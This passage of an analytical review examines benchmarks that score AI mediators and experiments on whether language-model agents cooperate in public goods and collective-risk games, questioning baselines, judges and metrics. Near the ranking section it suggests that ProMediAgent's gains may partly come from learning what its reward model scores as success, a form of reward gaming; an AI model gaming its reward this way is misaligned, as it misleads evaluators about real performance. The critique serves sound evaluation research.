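The mediators fall into two groups, and the ten-point gap between them is too large to be noise. The order within the top group is less certain. Yun and colleagues ran each mediator only once under most conditions. In the general condition, where they ran each three times, the averages typically varied by about three points either way. If the other conditions are equally noisy, a difference between two overall averages has a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points, which is larger than GPT-5.4-mini's lead over Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.2.

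The two proprietary models have higher overall averages than the open ones, and Yun and colleagues conclude that they lead. In the general condition, however, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 both beat them. The proprietary models' advantage, if they have one, is that their performance drops less when the conditions change.

The gains also differ by domain:

| Domain | Average gain | Lowest mediator | Highest mediator |
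|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 41.3 | −7.9 | 55.6 |
| Healthcare | 35.6 | 22.9 | 48.6 |
| Environmental | 25.4 | 16.7 | 35.0 |
| Business-to-business | 24.5 | 14.5 | 34.6 |
| Public policy | 22.4 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| International | 22.2 | 13.4 | 33.8 |
| Legal | 19.0 | −1.2 | 41.2 |
| Intra-organisational | 16.6 | 8.2 | 29.5 |

On their project page, Yun and colleagues write that four mediators close half the gap in transactional disputes, but none does in any other domain. They warn that a benchmark limited to transactional disputes would overstate how well models mediate. This is plausible, but each domain has only five disputes. Running them under 15 conditions with eight mediators gives a precise average for those five, but it is weak evidence of how another five would have turned out. One or two unusually hard-to-settle workplace disputes could put the intra-organisational domain at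 the bottom.

A gain of 34 could come from partial progress on every dispute or from full agreement on some of them, so it also doesn't show that the mediator settled a third of the disputes. Yun and colleagues don't report how many mediated runs ended in a settlement, although their simulation records it. They contrast their results with settlement rates of 80–90% in earlier tests, but a settlement rate is a different measurement, and the earlier tests weren't limited to disputes that had failed to settle.

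A high consensus score also doesn't mean the deal was fair. In the sample dialogue on Yun and colleagues' project page, the ousted co-creator of an app wants equity in the company, which will offer only cash. The mediator asks both sides to state their bottom line for a mix of the two, in front of each other. The co-creator immediately asks for 3% of the company plus $45 million. The parties later agree on guaranteed cash and an earnout (payments that depend on the company's later performance), and agreement on that topic rises from 1 to 5. The summary doesn't mention equity, so the mediator's question may have helped one side more than the other, which the consensus score can't detect. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure fairness or how satisfied the parties are.

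### Does it help to speak more often?

Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B intervene about twice as often as DeepSeek-V3.2. They have the best timeliness scores but the worst gains. Yun and colleagues conclude that intervening early and often does not make up for a lack of useful content.

A mediator can score high on timeliness just by talking often. One that spoke after every turn would score 100. Solar-Pro-3 speaks after 32% of turns and scores 84.6, but a mediator speaking at random at that rate would score about 79. Nemotron-3-120B speaks after 15% of turns and scores 72, compared with about 54 for random remarks at that rate. This rough calculation assumes evenly spaced opportunities to respond. It suggests that Nemotron is better than Solar-Pro-3 at noticing drops in consensus, even though it has the lowest timeliness score of all.

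So far, models have done poorly at choosing when to intervene as mediators. *CC-Mediation* (2026), a later test of mediation in cross-cultural conflicts, found that they identified the right turn for an intervention less than 33% of the time.

The two most talkative models may just be worse at mediation, so the table doesn't establish that talking too much causes low gains. Two of the quietest models, Nemotron-3-120B and Gemma-4-26B, also have low gains. A tester could isolate the effect of frequency by varying only how readily a single model speaks.

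Some evidence from real groups suggests that a facilitator can speak less often without doing harm. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, had an AI model learn its own rules for facilitating conversations among three people. With these rules, it took 24.7% fewer turns than with instructions written by the researchers, and the groups reported less friction and were about as productive. However, the two sets of instructions also differed in what they told the facilitator to say, and the groups came from two separate studies. The groups were also doing ordinary tasks, with less hostility than the disputes in SoCRATES.

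### Competing and accommodating parties

Conflict mode has the largest effect on the mediators. Compared with the general condition, consensus gain falls by 19 to 64 points when the parties compete and by 14 to 67 points when they accommodate. Qwen3-235B has the largest drop in both cases. Its gain in the general condition is about 56, so its gain in both of these modes must be slightly below zero, which means the parties end up further from agreement than they would without the mediator.

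The drop for competing parties makes sense because they put their own interests first, so a good suggestion has less effect on them. ProMediate's competing parties also made the least progress, with or without a mediator.

The drop for accommodating parties is much more surprising, because these parties are supposed to put the other side's interests first. Yun and colleagues interpret it as a sign that one-sided conflicts require a skill the mediators lack, but the drop may instead come from the baseline.

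SoCRATES selects disputes that fail to settle in the general condition, but accommodating parties may well settle the same disputes without help. If an unmediated run ends in full agreement, the formula can't give the mediator a positive gain. If it ends close to full agreement, a slightly worse mediated run gets a large negative gain. Yun and colleagues don't publish the unmediated scores for each condition, which would show how often these cases occur. Without those scores, the result for accommodating parties is weak evidence that the mediators failed.

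### Larger groups, strong emotions and culture

A third disputant lowers the gains of GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 much more than those of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, although all four have similar overall averages. Yun and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of keeping track of more people's positions. The scoring could also contribute, because the published judge prompt asks for the agreement "between two parties" and the paper doesn't explain how the judge combines the views of three.

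When both parties are emotionally reactive, every mediator does worse, and larger models are no more robust than smaller ones. Several mediators do as well with two composed parties as in the general condition. These results are easier to trust than most because Yun and colleagues checked that DeepSeek-V3.2 follows instructions about reactivity. Human raters compared pairs of its conversations and identified the more reactive one 87% of the time.

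Culture has the smallest effect. Gains shrink as the parties' cultural profiles move further from US norms, and Yun and colleagues conclude that the mediators are weaker on East Asian values. But each profile is only a summary of a country's scores on six dimensions, such as individualism, and everyone negotiates in English. The decline may reflect how DeepSeek-V3.2 simulates Korean or Chinese negotiators, and it can't show how well the mediators would work with Korean or Chinese people.

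The best time to intervene also seems to vary. The mediator's remarks are most effective early in conversations with difficult conflict modes or strong emotions. They work best later if there is a third disputant or a long history, because there is then more to summarise. Effectiveness is not compared with a baseline, so these patterns could also reflect when consensus tends to rise by itself.

### Choosing hard cases and regression to the mean

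A dispute that would settle half the time without a mediator still has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row through bad luck. When Yun and colleagues rerun a dispute that failed three times, it will probably do better with or without a mediator, because cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time, an effect called regression to the mean.

Keeping only disputes that failed to settle in three runs becomes a problem if one of those runs also serves as the baseline. Suppose that 20% of the selected disputes would settle without help in a new run, as expected if the chances of settling were spread evenly between 0 and 1 before filtering. A fifth of the disputes would then settle even with a mediator that had no influence, and each would count as closing the whole gap. If the rest ended where they had before, the mediator's average gain would be 20.

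The paper doesn't make clear whether this happened. Yun and colleagues write that the filtering simulation "also serves as the unperturbed baseline", and in their appendix they describe the general condition as a baseline kept from the selection stage. This suggests they reused a failed run, but they may have meant only that they reused the scenario.

Reuse would barely affect the overall average, because the general condition is one of 15 and a bias of 20 points there would raise the average by only 1.3. But the bias would distort every comparison between the general condition and the others, for which Yun and colleagues made separate unmediated runs. The average gain is about 43 points in the general condition and about 25 in the rest. A bias of 20 points would account for all of that difference, and the mediators' apparent failures under changed conditions would partly reflect gains returning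 to their unbiased level.

Some evidence counts against a bias that large. Several mediators do as well with composed parties as in the general condition. If the general scores were badly inflated, these mediators should do worse with composed parties, unless those parties are also easier to help. The general condition also remained the strongest when Qwen3-235B replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 as the disputants. This also counts against a large bias if the new disputants had their own baselines, which the paper doesn't specify.

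The same problem occurs in other benchmarks. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed a test of whether written instructions help coding agents. In 58% of their comparisons, every run without the instructions had failed, so the instructions couldn't make the result worse. They also tried a rule that decided when to load the instructions, based on the scores without them. The rule appeared to improve results by 2–3 points, but it still produced gains of 4–7 points after they shuffled the labels to remove any real effect. On held-out runs, it produced no significant improvement.

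The solution is to choose the cases with one set of runs and measure the baseline with another. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of AI models that train on their own output, selected problems using eight attempts at each and measured them again with 128 new attempts. Regression to the mean still occurred, but it could no longer be mistaken for an effect of the training. For SoCRATES, a fresh baseline for the general condition would take only 40 runs on top of the 4,800 it already has.

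Hale and Gratch didn't select disputes by their outcome. They gave separate groups of human sellers an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or none. Talks failed in 47.3% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58.0% with the human mediator and 54.2% with none. The differences weren't statistically significant, but each group had only 50 to 59 disputes. The AI mediator's seven-point advantage over no mediator has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the results are consistent with either a substantial benefit or some harm.

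### DeepSeek in three roles

DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the disputants, judges the conversations and is one of the eight mediators. It might respond better to suggestions that resemble its own, or score them more generously, but there is no obvious sign of this, since it came third overall as a mediator.

Yun and colleagues had Qwen3-235B score the same conversations again. The average gain hardly changed (26.5 instead of 25.9), and the two judges' results had a rank correlation of 0.79. The correlation was only 0.41 for timeliness, so that score depends heavily on the judge. But Qwen3-235B is also one of the eight mediators, and the published comparison gives only averages across all of them, so it doesn't show whether each judge favours its own model. Using a judge that is not one of the mediators could settle this.

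They also tested three of the mediators with Qwen3-235B playing the disputants. The size of the gains changed, but each mediator kept roughly the same strengths and weaknesses, so the results are less likely to depend on one model's quirks. The disputes were still ones that DeepSeek-V3.2 had failed to settle, and another model or a pair of people might find different disputes hard.

### Mediators that nobody has tested

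The two proprietary mediators are the smaller, cheaper versions of their models, although Yun and colleagues describe their mediators as frontier models. The full GPT-5.4 wrote the scenarios, and both it and Gemini-3.1-Pro took part in the check on simulated disputants, but neither mediated. The 34.4% is therefore the best result among small and open models from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and it does not establish the limit of what AI mediators can do.

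Nobody seems to have published a run with a stronger mediator since. The larger Qwen model's gain is almost twice the smaller one's, which suggests that stronger models would do better. But size alone is a poor predictor, because Nemotron-3-120B does no better than the much smaller Gemma-4-26B. Testing a new mediator on the general condition would take only 40 conversations, plus 40 new baselines that could be reused for every model tested later.

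## How is mediation scored in legal, cross-cultural and online disputes?

ProMediate and SoCRATES score a mediator mainly by how much the parties come to agree. Yun and colleagues point out that good mediation can also restore trust and repair hurt feelings, which a consensus score doesn't capture. People also disagree about what counts as success for human mediators. Bercovitch's *Mediation Success or Failure* gives the example of the Oslo talks between Israel and the PLO, which commentators could judge in many different ways.

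Four other benchmarks use broader or different targets. Chen and colleagues' legal simulation, AgentMediation, and Wei and colleagues' ProMediConv both cover civil disputes in China. *CC-Mediation* covers conflicts between people from different cultures. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) covers flame wars, long exchanges of hostile messages online.

| Benchmark | Disputes | What counts as success |
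|---|---|---|
| AgentMediation | 330 real civil disputes | Every party accepts the final proposal, with separate scores for satisfaction, consensus and the risk of going to court |
| ProMediConv | 972 real cases from books on mediation | The dispute is resolved within 20 turns, with a separate score for how far each party's behaviour shifts |
| CC-Mediation | 1,661 generated dialogues | A speaker comes to see the other's culture as equally valid |
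| Flame-war study | 737 Reddit threads | A fair analysis of the quarrel and a calming message, followed by less hostile replies |

### Accepting a deal and being satisfied with it

The disputes in AgentMediation come from a database that China's Supreme People's Court published without the mediation dialogues. DeepSeek-V3 therefore plays the mediator and the two to six parties, in five stages:

1. The system describes the dispute to everyone.
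2. The parties and the mediator introduce themselves and state their positions.
3. The mediator receives the established facts and drafts a proposal, with the points of contention and the relevant law.
4. Everyone bargains over the proposal for up to five rounds.
5. The mediator writes a final solution, and each party accepts it, rejects it or remains undecided.

Each party also rates its satisfaction on a five-level scale, which Chen and colleagues convert to a score from 0 to 100. An LLM judge rates consensus and litigation risk in the same way.

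In each cell of the table below, the first figure is for disputes where one randomly chosen party has the conflict mode, and the second is for disputes where all parties have it.

| Conflict mode | Success | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 54.8 | 71.0 | 24.0 |
| Compromising | 95% / 99% | 55.7 / 58.7 | 72.5 / 75.3 | 22.5 / 19.3 |
| Collaborating | 93% / 99% | 57.7 / 61.1 | 73.3 / 76.3 | 21.3 / 19.0 |
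| Accommodating | 88% / 97% | 54.2 / 53.4 | 71.5 / 75.5 | 21.0 / 16.8 |
| Avoiding | 54% / 37% | 49.6 / 44.7 | 64.8 / 60.8 | 26.5 / 25.5 |
| Competing | 29% / 11% | 43.2 / 35.0 | 53.3 / 33.0 | 40.5 / 64.0 |

A single competing party cuts the success rate from 82% to 29%. When everyone accommodates, the parties accept the deal almost as often as when everyone collaborates, but they are less satisfied with it (53 versus 61). Chen and colleagues call this "surface-level consensus", outward agreement among people who remain dissatisfied, which the success rate alone would not show.

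They also conclude that avoiding lowers the visible risk of litigation but also lowers satisfaction and consensus. The results clearly show the drop in satisfaction and consensus, but not the lower risk. Avoiding parties have a lower risk than competing ones, but a slightly higher risk than parties with no assigned mode. In a further run on 100 disputes, which Chen and colleagues report in their appendix, the risk was 41.0 when everyone avoided and 26.8 with no assigned mode.

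That run also casts doubt on the absolute scores. In it, competing parties had an average consensus of 3.0, compared with 33.0 in the main results, although their success rates were similar (8% and 11%). A 30-point gap is too large to be chance, so something else must have changed, perhaps the judge's prompt. It is therefore safer to compare scores within a run than between runs.

The main figures also seem to come from fewer than 330 disputes. Before rounding, all but one of the consensus and risk scores in the table are exact multiples of 0.25, which fits averages over 100 disputes but not over 330. With 100 disputes, a success rate of 82% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points.

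The parties' instructions affect the outcome more than the dispute does. When Chen and colleagues rewrote disputes to emphasise a fight over scarce resources, mediation succeeded in 55% of cases if the parties had no assigned conflict mode, 90% if they were collaborating and 1% if they were competing. Letting avoiding parties change their approach during the talks raised success from 36% to 85%. The scores for a conflict mode therefore partly measure how rigidly a model follows its instructions, and real disputants have no such instructions.

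### Movement before a settlement

ProMediConv measures how the parties change during the conversation. Wei and colleagues scanned cases from 15 books and used language models to turn them into dialogues that keep the documented facts and outcomes. The cases have 3.5 parties on average. Each of the mediator's remarks is labeled with one of 11 strategies, such as combining law with morality, asking a party to consider the other side's view, bringing in a friend or relative, or staying vague about who was to blame.

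Each party is in one of four behaviour states:

| State | The party's behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Denies any responsibility or problem |
| 1 | Admits some of the facts but not full responsibility |
| 2 | Accepts mediation and argues over details |
| 3 | Explicitly accepts the resolution |

Mean Attribute Difference (MAD) is the average change in state. If case $k$ has $P_k$ parties and there are $N$ cases,

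$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{P_k}\sum_{i=1}^{P_k}\left(a_i^{\text{final}} - a_i^{\text{initial}}\right),$$

where $a_i$ is the state of party $i$.

In one case, two cats attack Mrs Qiu's dog and then bite and scratch her when she kicks them. She wants the cats' owner, Mr Li, to pay her medical costs. In one simulated mediation, both parties move from state 0 to state 3, so the case scores $(3+3)/2 = 3$. In another, the mediator announces an agreement while Mr Li still accepts only partial responsibility (state 1) and Mrs Qiu is asking for her costs to be fairly covered (state 2). If both started at 0, the score is $(1+2)/2 = 1.5$, which matches the published figure.

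The success rate counts both mediations as resolved, and the second even looks more efficient because it took 12 turns instead of 14. Wei and colleagues call this a "short-cut resolution", and it is a good reason to measure more than whether the parties settle.

However, MAD scores every party as if they had something to admit. Mrs Qiu is in state 0 when she asks Mr Li to pay all her medical costs, and in state 3 when she accepts part of them. A mediator could therefore raise its score by persuading an injured person to give up a fair claim. A mediator can also earn little credit in disputes between reasonable people, since a party that starts in state 2 can gain at most one point.

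### A change of perspective without a deal

In *CC-Mediation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues don't require the speakers to agree on anything. Each dialogue has about ten turns between two people from different countries, whose values clash on something like family or religion. The mediator tries to move one of them along the six stages of the Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity, a theory by Milton Bennett:

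| Stage | How the speaker treats cultural difference |
|---|---|
| 0. Denial | Doesn't notice that culture matters to the disagreement |
| 1. Defense | Sees the other culture as a threat, in terms of us and them |
| 2. Minimization | Assumes that everyone shares the speaker's own norms |
| 3. Acceptance | Recognises the other culture's view as equally valid |
| 4. Adaptation | Can discuss the issue from within the other culture's view |
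| 5. Integration | Moves easily between several cultural views |

Conflicts start in one of the first three stages, and mediation succeeds if the speaker reaches one of the last three. In one dialogue, Kelly, an American, wants to give a friend champagne, while Omar, a Mongolian, wants to give him a cashmere scarf. After the mediator asks what each gift means to them, Omar explains that the scarf stands for warmth and respect in his culture. The benchmark labels this reply Acceptance, which counts as success. AgentMediation would count the same dialogue as a failure because the two still haven't chosen a gift. The label is debatable, because Omar talks only about his own culture and never acknowledges Kelly's view.

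To measure whether an improvement lasts, Lee and colleagues use the area under a curve (AUC). If $s(\tau)$ is the speaker's stage at time $\tau$, which runs from 0 to 1 over the dialogue, and $s_{\text{pre}}$ is the stage just before the intervention, then

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 \left(s(\tau) - s_{\text{pre}}\right)d\tau.$$

A speaker who moves from Defense to Acceptance at the start of the scored period and stays there scores about 2. One who makes the same move halfway through scores about 1, and one who briefly improves and then relapses scores close to 0.

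The other metric, the signed Wasserstein-1 distance, picks up smaller shifts. A labelling model gives a probability for each stage, and the metric measures how far the probability moves along the scale:

$$W_1 = \pm\sum_{i=0}^{4}\left|F_{\text{pre}}(i) - F_{\text{post}}(i)\right|.$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that the speaker is at stage $i$ or lower. The sign is positive if the average stage rises. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to Defense and 0.4 to Minimization before the intervention, and 0.5 each to Minimization and Acceptance afterwards, the distance is $0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1$ stages.

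Like SoCRATES's effectiveness score, both metrics compare moments within the same dialogue and have no matched baseline. There is some evidence that the missing baseline matters. When Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, chose when to speak, its average AUC was 0.66 at the right turn and 0.99 at a wrong one. The simulation tells a speaker to start the conflict at a preset turn, and a mediator that speaks earlier cancels that instruction. Lee and colleagues attribute the higher score to natural drift in a conversation where no conflict was triggered. Three of the six models they tested as mediators scored only about 0.7 at the right turn, so drift could account for much of their apparent success.

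### One model in every role

GPT-4o-mini plays both speakers in CC-Mediation, writes the reference mediations, labels the stages and rates the mediators' remarks. Its reference mediations average an AUC of 1.64 on the 158 test dialogues, while the six tested models score between 0.68 and 1.44 without guidance about the stages. Some of this gap could come from GPT-4o-mini favouring its own writing, as GPT-4.1 may have done in ProMediate.

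Lee and colleagues tested whether the positive scores came only from GPT-4o-mini favouring its own output. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku as the mediator or the speakers, and Qwen3-14B as the labeller. AUC stayed between 0.71 and 0.90 in all seven combinations they completed. With GPT-4o-mini in the other roles, a Claude mediator did slightly better than a GPT-4o-mini mediator (0.90 against 0.82), so self-favouring doesn't fully explain the positive scores. But changing the labeller lowered AUC by 0.10 to 0.15, more than most of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking.

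The reference mediations are also a weak standard. GPT-4o-mini wrote them with guidance on the right approach for each stage, but only 41 of the 158 scored better on both metrics than a version written without that guidance. Lee and colleagues removed mediations that failed this comparison from the training data but kept them in the test set, so a model could match the reference score without mediating especially well.

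After training on these dialogues, Llama-3.1-8B spoke at the right turn 98% of the time, up from 33%, and GPT-4o-mini rated its remarks 4.2 out of 5, up from 2.9. When Lee and colleagues withheld every dialogue involving China, Canada or Japan from training and then tested the model on those dialogues, it still spoke at the right turn 84% of the time, but its remarks were rated only 2.0. The model seems to have learned to recognise the start of a simulated conflict more reliably than it learned to mediate between unfamiliar cultures.

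### Calming a flame war

Li and colleagues split mediation into two tasks. In "judgment", the model identifies unfair claims, emotional triggers and the points where the quarrel escalated. In "steering", it writes a message to calm things down. Their Reddit threads average 7 to 33 users, depending on the topic, which is more than in the other benchmarks.

Each thread has its own scoring criteria. GPT-5, Gemini-2.5 and Claude-4.5 each propose five to ten principles for mediating that dispute well, and GPT-4.1 merges the lists. Three people then keep, edit or delete each principle, and a judge model scores the mediation from 1 to 10 against the final list. This avoids applying one generic standard of tact to arguments about football and religion.

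The 12 models' average scores range only from 7.81 to 8.41. Closed models tended to score higher, and Li and colleagues conclude that they clearly outperform open ones, but GPT-5 (8.21) is just behind Qwen3-8B (8.23), a small open model. The judge was also a small model, Llama-3-8B, and the paper gives no margins of error, so differences this small don't justify much confidence in the ranking.

A second test has a language model simulate the users' replies and counts words from a list of hostile terms. The toxicity score ranges from 25.4 with Qwen3-4B as the mediator to 39.9 with Qwen2.5-7B. Li and colleagues conclude that mediation reduces toxicity, but they give no scores for the same threads without a mediator, so readers can't check this. They also name two different models as the simulator. If it was Qwen3-4B, the mediator with the lowest toxicity score was the same model that simulated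 the users.

Even a real drop in toxicity would not necessarily mean that mediation had worked, because people also use fewer hostile words when they give up and leave. The simulated users were about equally argumentative with every mediator, scoring between 6.0 and 6.4.

Using a language model to label toxicity would cause a different problem by flagging comments that people don't consider toxic. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports that human raters called 7.6% of news comments toxic, while Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet flagged 22% and 27%. Words like "you" triggered many of the false alarms. Li and colleagues found that human mediators say "you" more often than language models do, so toxicity labels from a language model could penalise people for speaking directly to each other.

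### How the target changes the ranking

The benchmarks have few models in common, so their rankings can't be compared directly. But each benchmark scores its models in several ways, and a model's rank can depend heavily on which score is used.

| Benchmark | Model | Higher rank | Lower rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMediConv | Qwen2.5-7B with AI feedback | Shift in behaviour: 1st of 25 | Settlement: 16th of 25 |
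| CC-Mediation | Llama-3.1-8B | Rated quality of its remarks: 1st of 6 | Lasting change of perspective: 6th of 6 |
| Flame-war study | GPT-4.1 | Judging the quarrel: 2nd of 12 | Steering it: 7th of 12 |
| Flame-war study | Qwen2.5-7B | Following the principles: 4th of 6 open models | Low toxicity: 6th of 6 open models |
| AgentMediation | GPT-4o-mini | Identifying the points of contention: 2nd of 7 | Citing the right law: 6th of 7 |

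Some of these differences are small. In CC-Mediation, for example, the three lowest AUC scores are 0.68, 0.69 and 0.72. CC-Mediation also rates how closely a remark follows a definition of mediation. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest AUC but a rating of only 3.34 out of 5, while Llama-3.1-8B's remarks were rated 4.51. ProMediate similarly found no correlation between the judged quality of an intervention and its effect.

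ProMediConv has the clearest example of training that raises the score it targets much more than another score. Wei and colleagues trained their own mediator, ProMediAgent, with a reward for resolving the dispute. This stage of training raised its success rate from 77% to 91%, the highest of any mediator tested, but raised its MAD only from 0.97 to 0.99, which ranked fourth. The same kind of model gave the reward and judged whether a mediation had succeeded, so part of the gain may come from ProMediAgent learning what that model scores as success. Its lead in success rate over the next-best mediator is only five percentage points on roughly 97 test cases, which could be chance.

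Settlement and satisfaction can move in opposite directions too. When Chen and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GLM-4-Plus, the success rate fell from 82% to 71%, while satisfaction rose from 55 to 67. Each model also played the parties, so this doesn't show which is the better mediator. GLM-4-Plus may play people who are slower to accept a deal and give higher ratings.

None of the four benchmarks measures whether the parties keep to their agreement, because the simulation ends when the conversation does. For human mediation, Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* reports separate average effects for settlement (+0.11), satisfaction with the outcome (+0.10) and compliance (+0.16). A mediator that pushes people into a deal they later break would score well on settlement but poorly on compliance.

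### Which scores have people checked?

Three of the four studies compared their scores with human judgements:

| Score | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentMediation, satisfaction | Three legal experts, 50 cases | Kappa of 0.36 |
| AgentMediation, consensus | Three legal experts, 50 cases | Kappa of 0.52 |
| AgentMediation, litigation risk | Three legal experts, 50 cases | Kappa of 0.67 |
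| ProMediConv, MAD | Eight experienced mediators judged whether disputes were resolved | Correlation of 0.74 |
| CC-Mediation, stage labels | Annotators reviewed 117 labels | 73% agreement |
| CC-Mediation, better of two mediations | Seven annotators, 93 pairs | 72% agreement |
| Flame-war study | People checked the principles but not the scores | None |

The legal experts agreed with each other about satisfaction no better than they agreed with the judge (a kappa of 0.34). Outsiders may be unable to tell from a transcript how satisfied the parties are. In experiments with human disputants, like Hale and Gratch's, researchers can ask the parties directly.

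The correlation for MAD looks strong, but its p-value of 0.004 suggests a sample of only about 13. With so small a sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. Wei and colleagues also argue that MAD tracks human judgement better than the success rate does, but they don't report the correlation between the success rate and human judgement, which they would need to show this.

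For CC-Mediation, the correlation between AUC and human ratings depended on what raters were asked. Six raters read 30 dialogues and rated whether they would come to see the other speaker's view as "real, legitimate, and equally valid" after the mediator's remark. Their ratings correlated with AUC at 0.64, but the question used the benchmark's own definition of Acceptance. When Lee and colleagues instead asked whether the intervention helped the two speakers understand each other, the correlation fell to 0.37. They also warn that a speaker may express acceptance just to save face or avoid a conflict.

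Chen and colleagues also had legal experts compare 20 simulated mediations with versions that other experts had written from the same case files. On most of the 18 aspects, the experts usually had no preference. They preferred the simulation for how effectively the parties communicated, and the human version for the mediator's awareness of fairness. Chen and colleagues conclude that their simulations are indistinguishable from real mediation on most criteria, but no transcripts of the real sessions were available, so the experts could only compare the simulations with other experts' ideas of how those sessions might have gone.

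## Do agents cooperate because the situation calls for it, or by habit?

A mediator has no stake in the deal it helps to reach, and a model gives up nothing when it picks a friendly line for one of SocialBench's positive characters. In games with payoffs, an agent has to give something up to help the group. An agent that does so may have weighed the stakes and the other players' behaviour, or it may contribute regardless of them. In the most careful experiment so far, most models reacted to what other players did but hardly at all to the size of the danger.

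### Three games

In the public goods game, each player divides an endowment between itself and a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and splits it equally among all players, including those who paid nothing. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, give five players 20 tokens each and multiply the pool by 1.6. If player $i$ contributes $c_i$, it earns

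$$\pi_i = 20 - c_i + \frac{1.6}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} c_j.$$

Each token in the pool is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but returns only 0.32 to the player who gave it.

| What the five players do | A contributor earns | A free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| All contribute 20 | 32 | – |
| Four contribute 20, one keeps everything | 25.6 | 45.6 |
| One contributes 20, four keep everything | 6.4 | 26.4 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

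A player earns 13.6 more tokens in a round by keeping its 20 tokens than by contributing them, whatever the others do. But all five players earn more if everyone contributes than if nobody does.

In the common-pool resource game, players harvest from a stock that grows back, such as a forest. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a restrained player takes half of an equal share of the stock and a greedy player takes the whole share. A full stock recovers completely by the next round if everyone shows restraint, but nothing is left to grow back if everyone is greedy.

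Huynh and colleagues use the collective-risk dilemma, which adds a threshold: unless the six players' pool reaches 120 units, they lose their savings with probability $p$. A fair share is 20 of a player's 40 units, or 2 in each of the ten rounds. If everyone pays it, each player keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps $40(1-p)$ on average, which is 36 units at a risk of 0.1 and 4 units at a risk of 0.9. These outcomes are equal at $p = 1/2$. Below that, a group that wants to maximise its expected money should pay nothing, so cooperating can be a mistake for the whole group.

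### Why copies of one model can't settle the question

Researchers often use the same model for every player. Suppose six copies each pay 2 units per round at a risk of 0.9 and reach the target exactly. At least three rules would produce this result. The table shows how much a player following each rule would pay in total, in this situation and in others.

| Rule | Six copies, risk 0.9 | Six copies, risk 0.1 | Five partners who never pay | Five partners who always pay 4 |
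|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 2 every round | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Start with 2, then copy the others' average | 20 | 20 | 2 | 38 |
| Maximise own expected payoff | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last rule assumes that the player correctly predicts what the others will do. All three rules give the same result in the first column. Changing the risk separates the last rule from the other two, but a fixed habit still looks the same as copying the others when all six players are copies of the same agent. Huynh and colleagues therefore varied both the risk and the partners in 3,950 games with five models.

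### Paying when there is no danger

In the first part of the experiment, six copies of each model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Units paid per player at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Share of the best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
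| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Four of the models paid about a fair share at every risk level above zero, and Grok 4.20 paid much more. In the original experiment, which used the same rules with people, groups reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1.

Success rates are a poor guide to how well the models played. Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Gemini's players kept 20 units each and Grok's only about 5, because Grok's continued paying after reaching it. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units a round for the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups almost always fell just short of the target.

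Four of the five models paid even at zero risk. This looks like habit, but the prompt may have encouraged it, since the models were told that the group "must" reach the target but not what they were trying to achieve. Huynh and colleagues tried neutral wording, which made little difference, and four models still paid 18 units or more at zero risk. The next table shows what happened when they also told each model that only its own final cash mattered.

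| Model | Risk 0 | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Payoff-maximising group | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the payments at zero risk disappeared. Without a stated goal, a model has to infer one, and helping the group reach its target is a reasonable inference. So for every model except Grok, the habit of paying at zero risk seems to have come mainly from a default assumption about the goal.

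The results at positive risk are harder to explain this way. Claude and Gemini were told that only their own cash mattered, yet they paid as much at a risk of 0.1 as at 0.9. Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its payment with the risk, from a low amount to a fair share. Misjudged odds probably don't explain this, because Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly when asked separately which strategy earned more on average. Strong risk aversion could still explain the answers and the payments, since a very cautious player might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. The results may also depend on how the goal was worded, since Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording.

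Agents show a similar lack of adjustment in other games. People usually contribute less as a public goods game goes on, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found this decline in only one of twelve models. A simple program that bases its contributions on what others contribute reproduced the decline, with its contributions falling from 48% of its endowment to 7%.

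### Partners who never change

In the second part of the experiment, one model played with five scripted partners. The group can't reach the target if the partners never contribute, and the partners reach it without help if they always contribute 4 units. Either way, the model does best by contributing nothing, but it has too little information at the start to determine this, so some early contributions are excusable.

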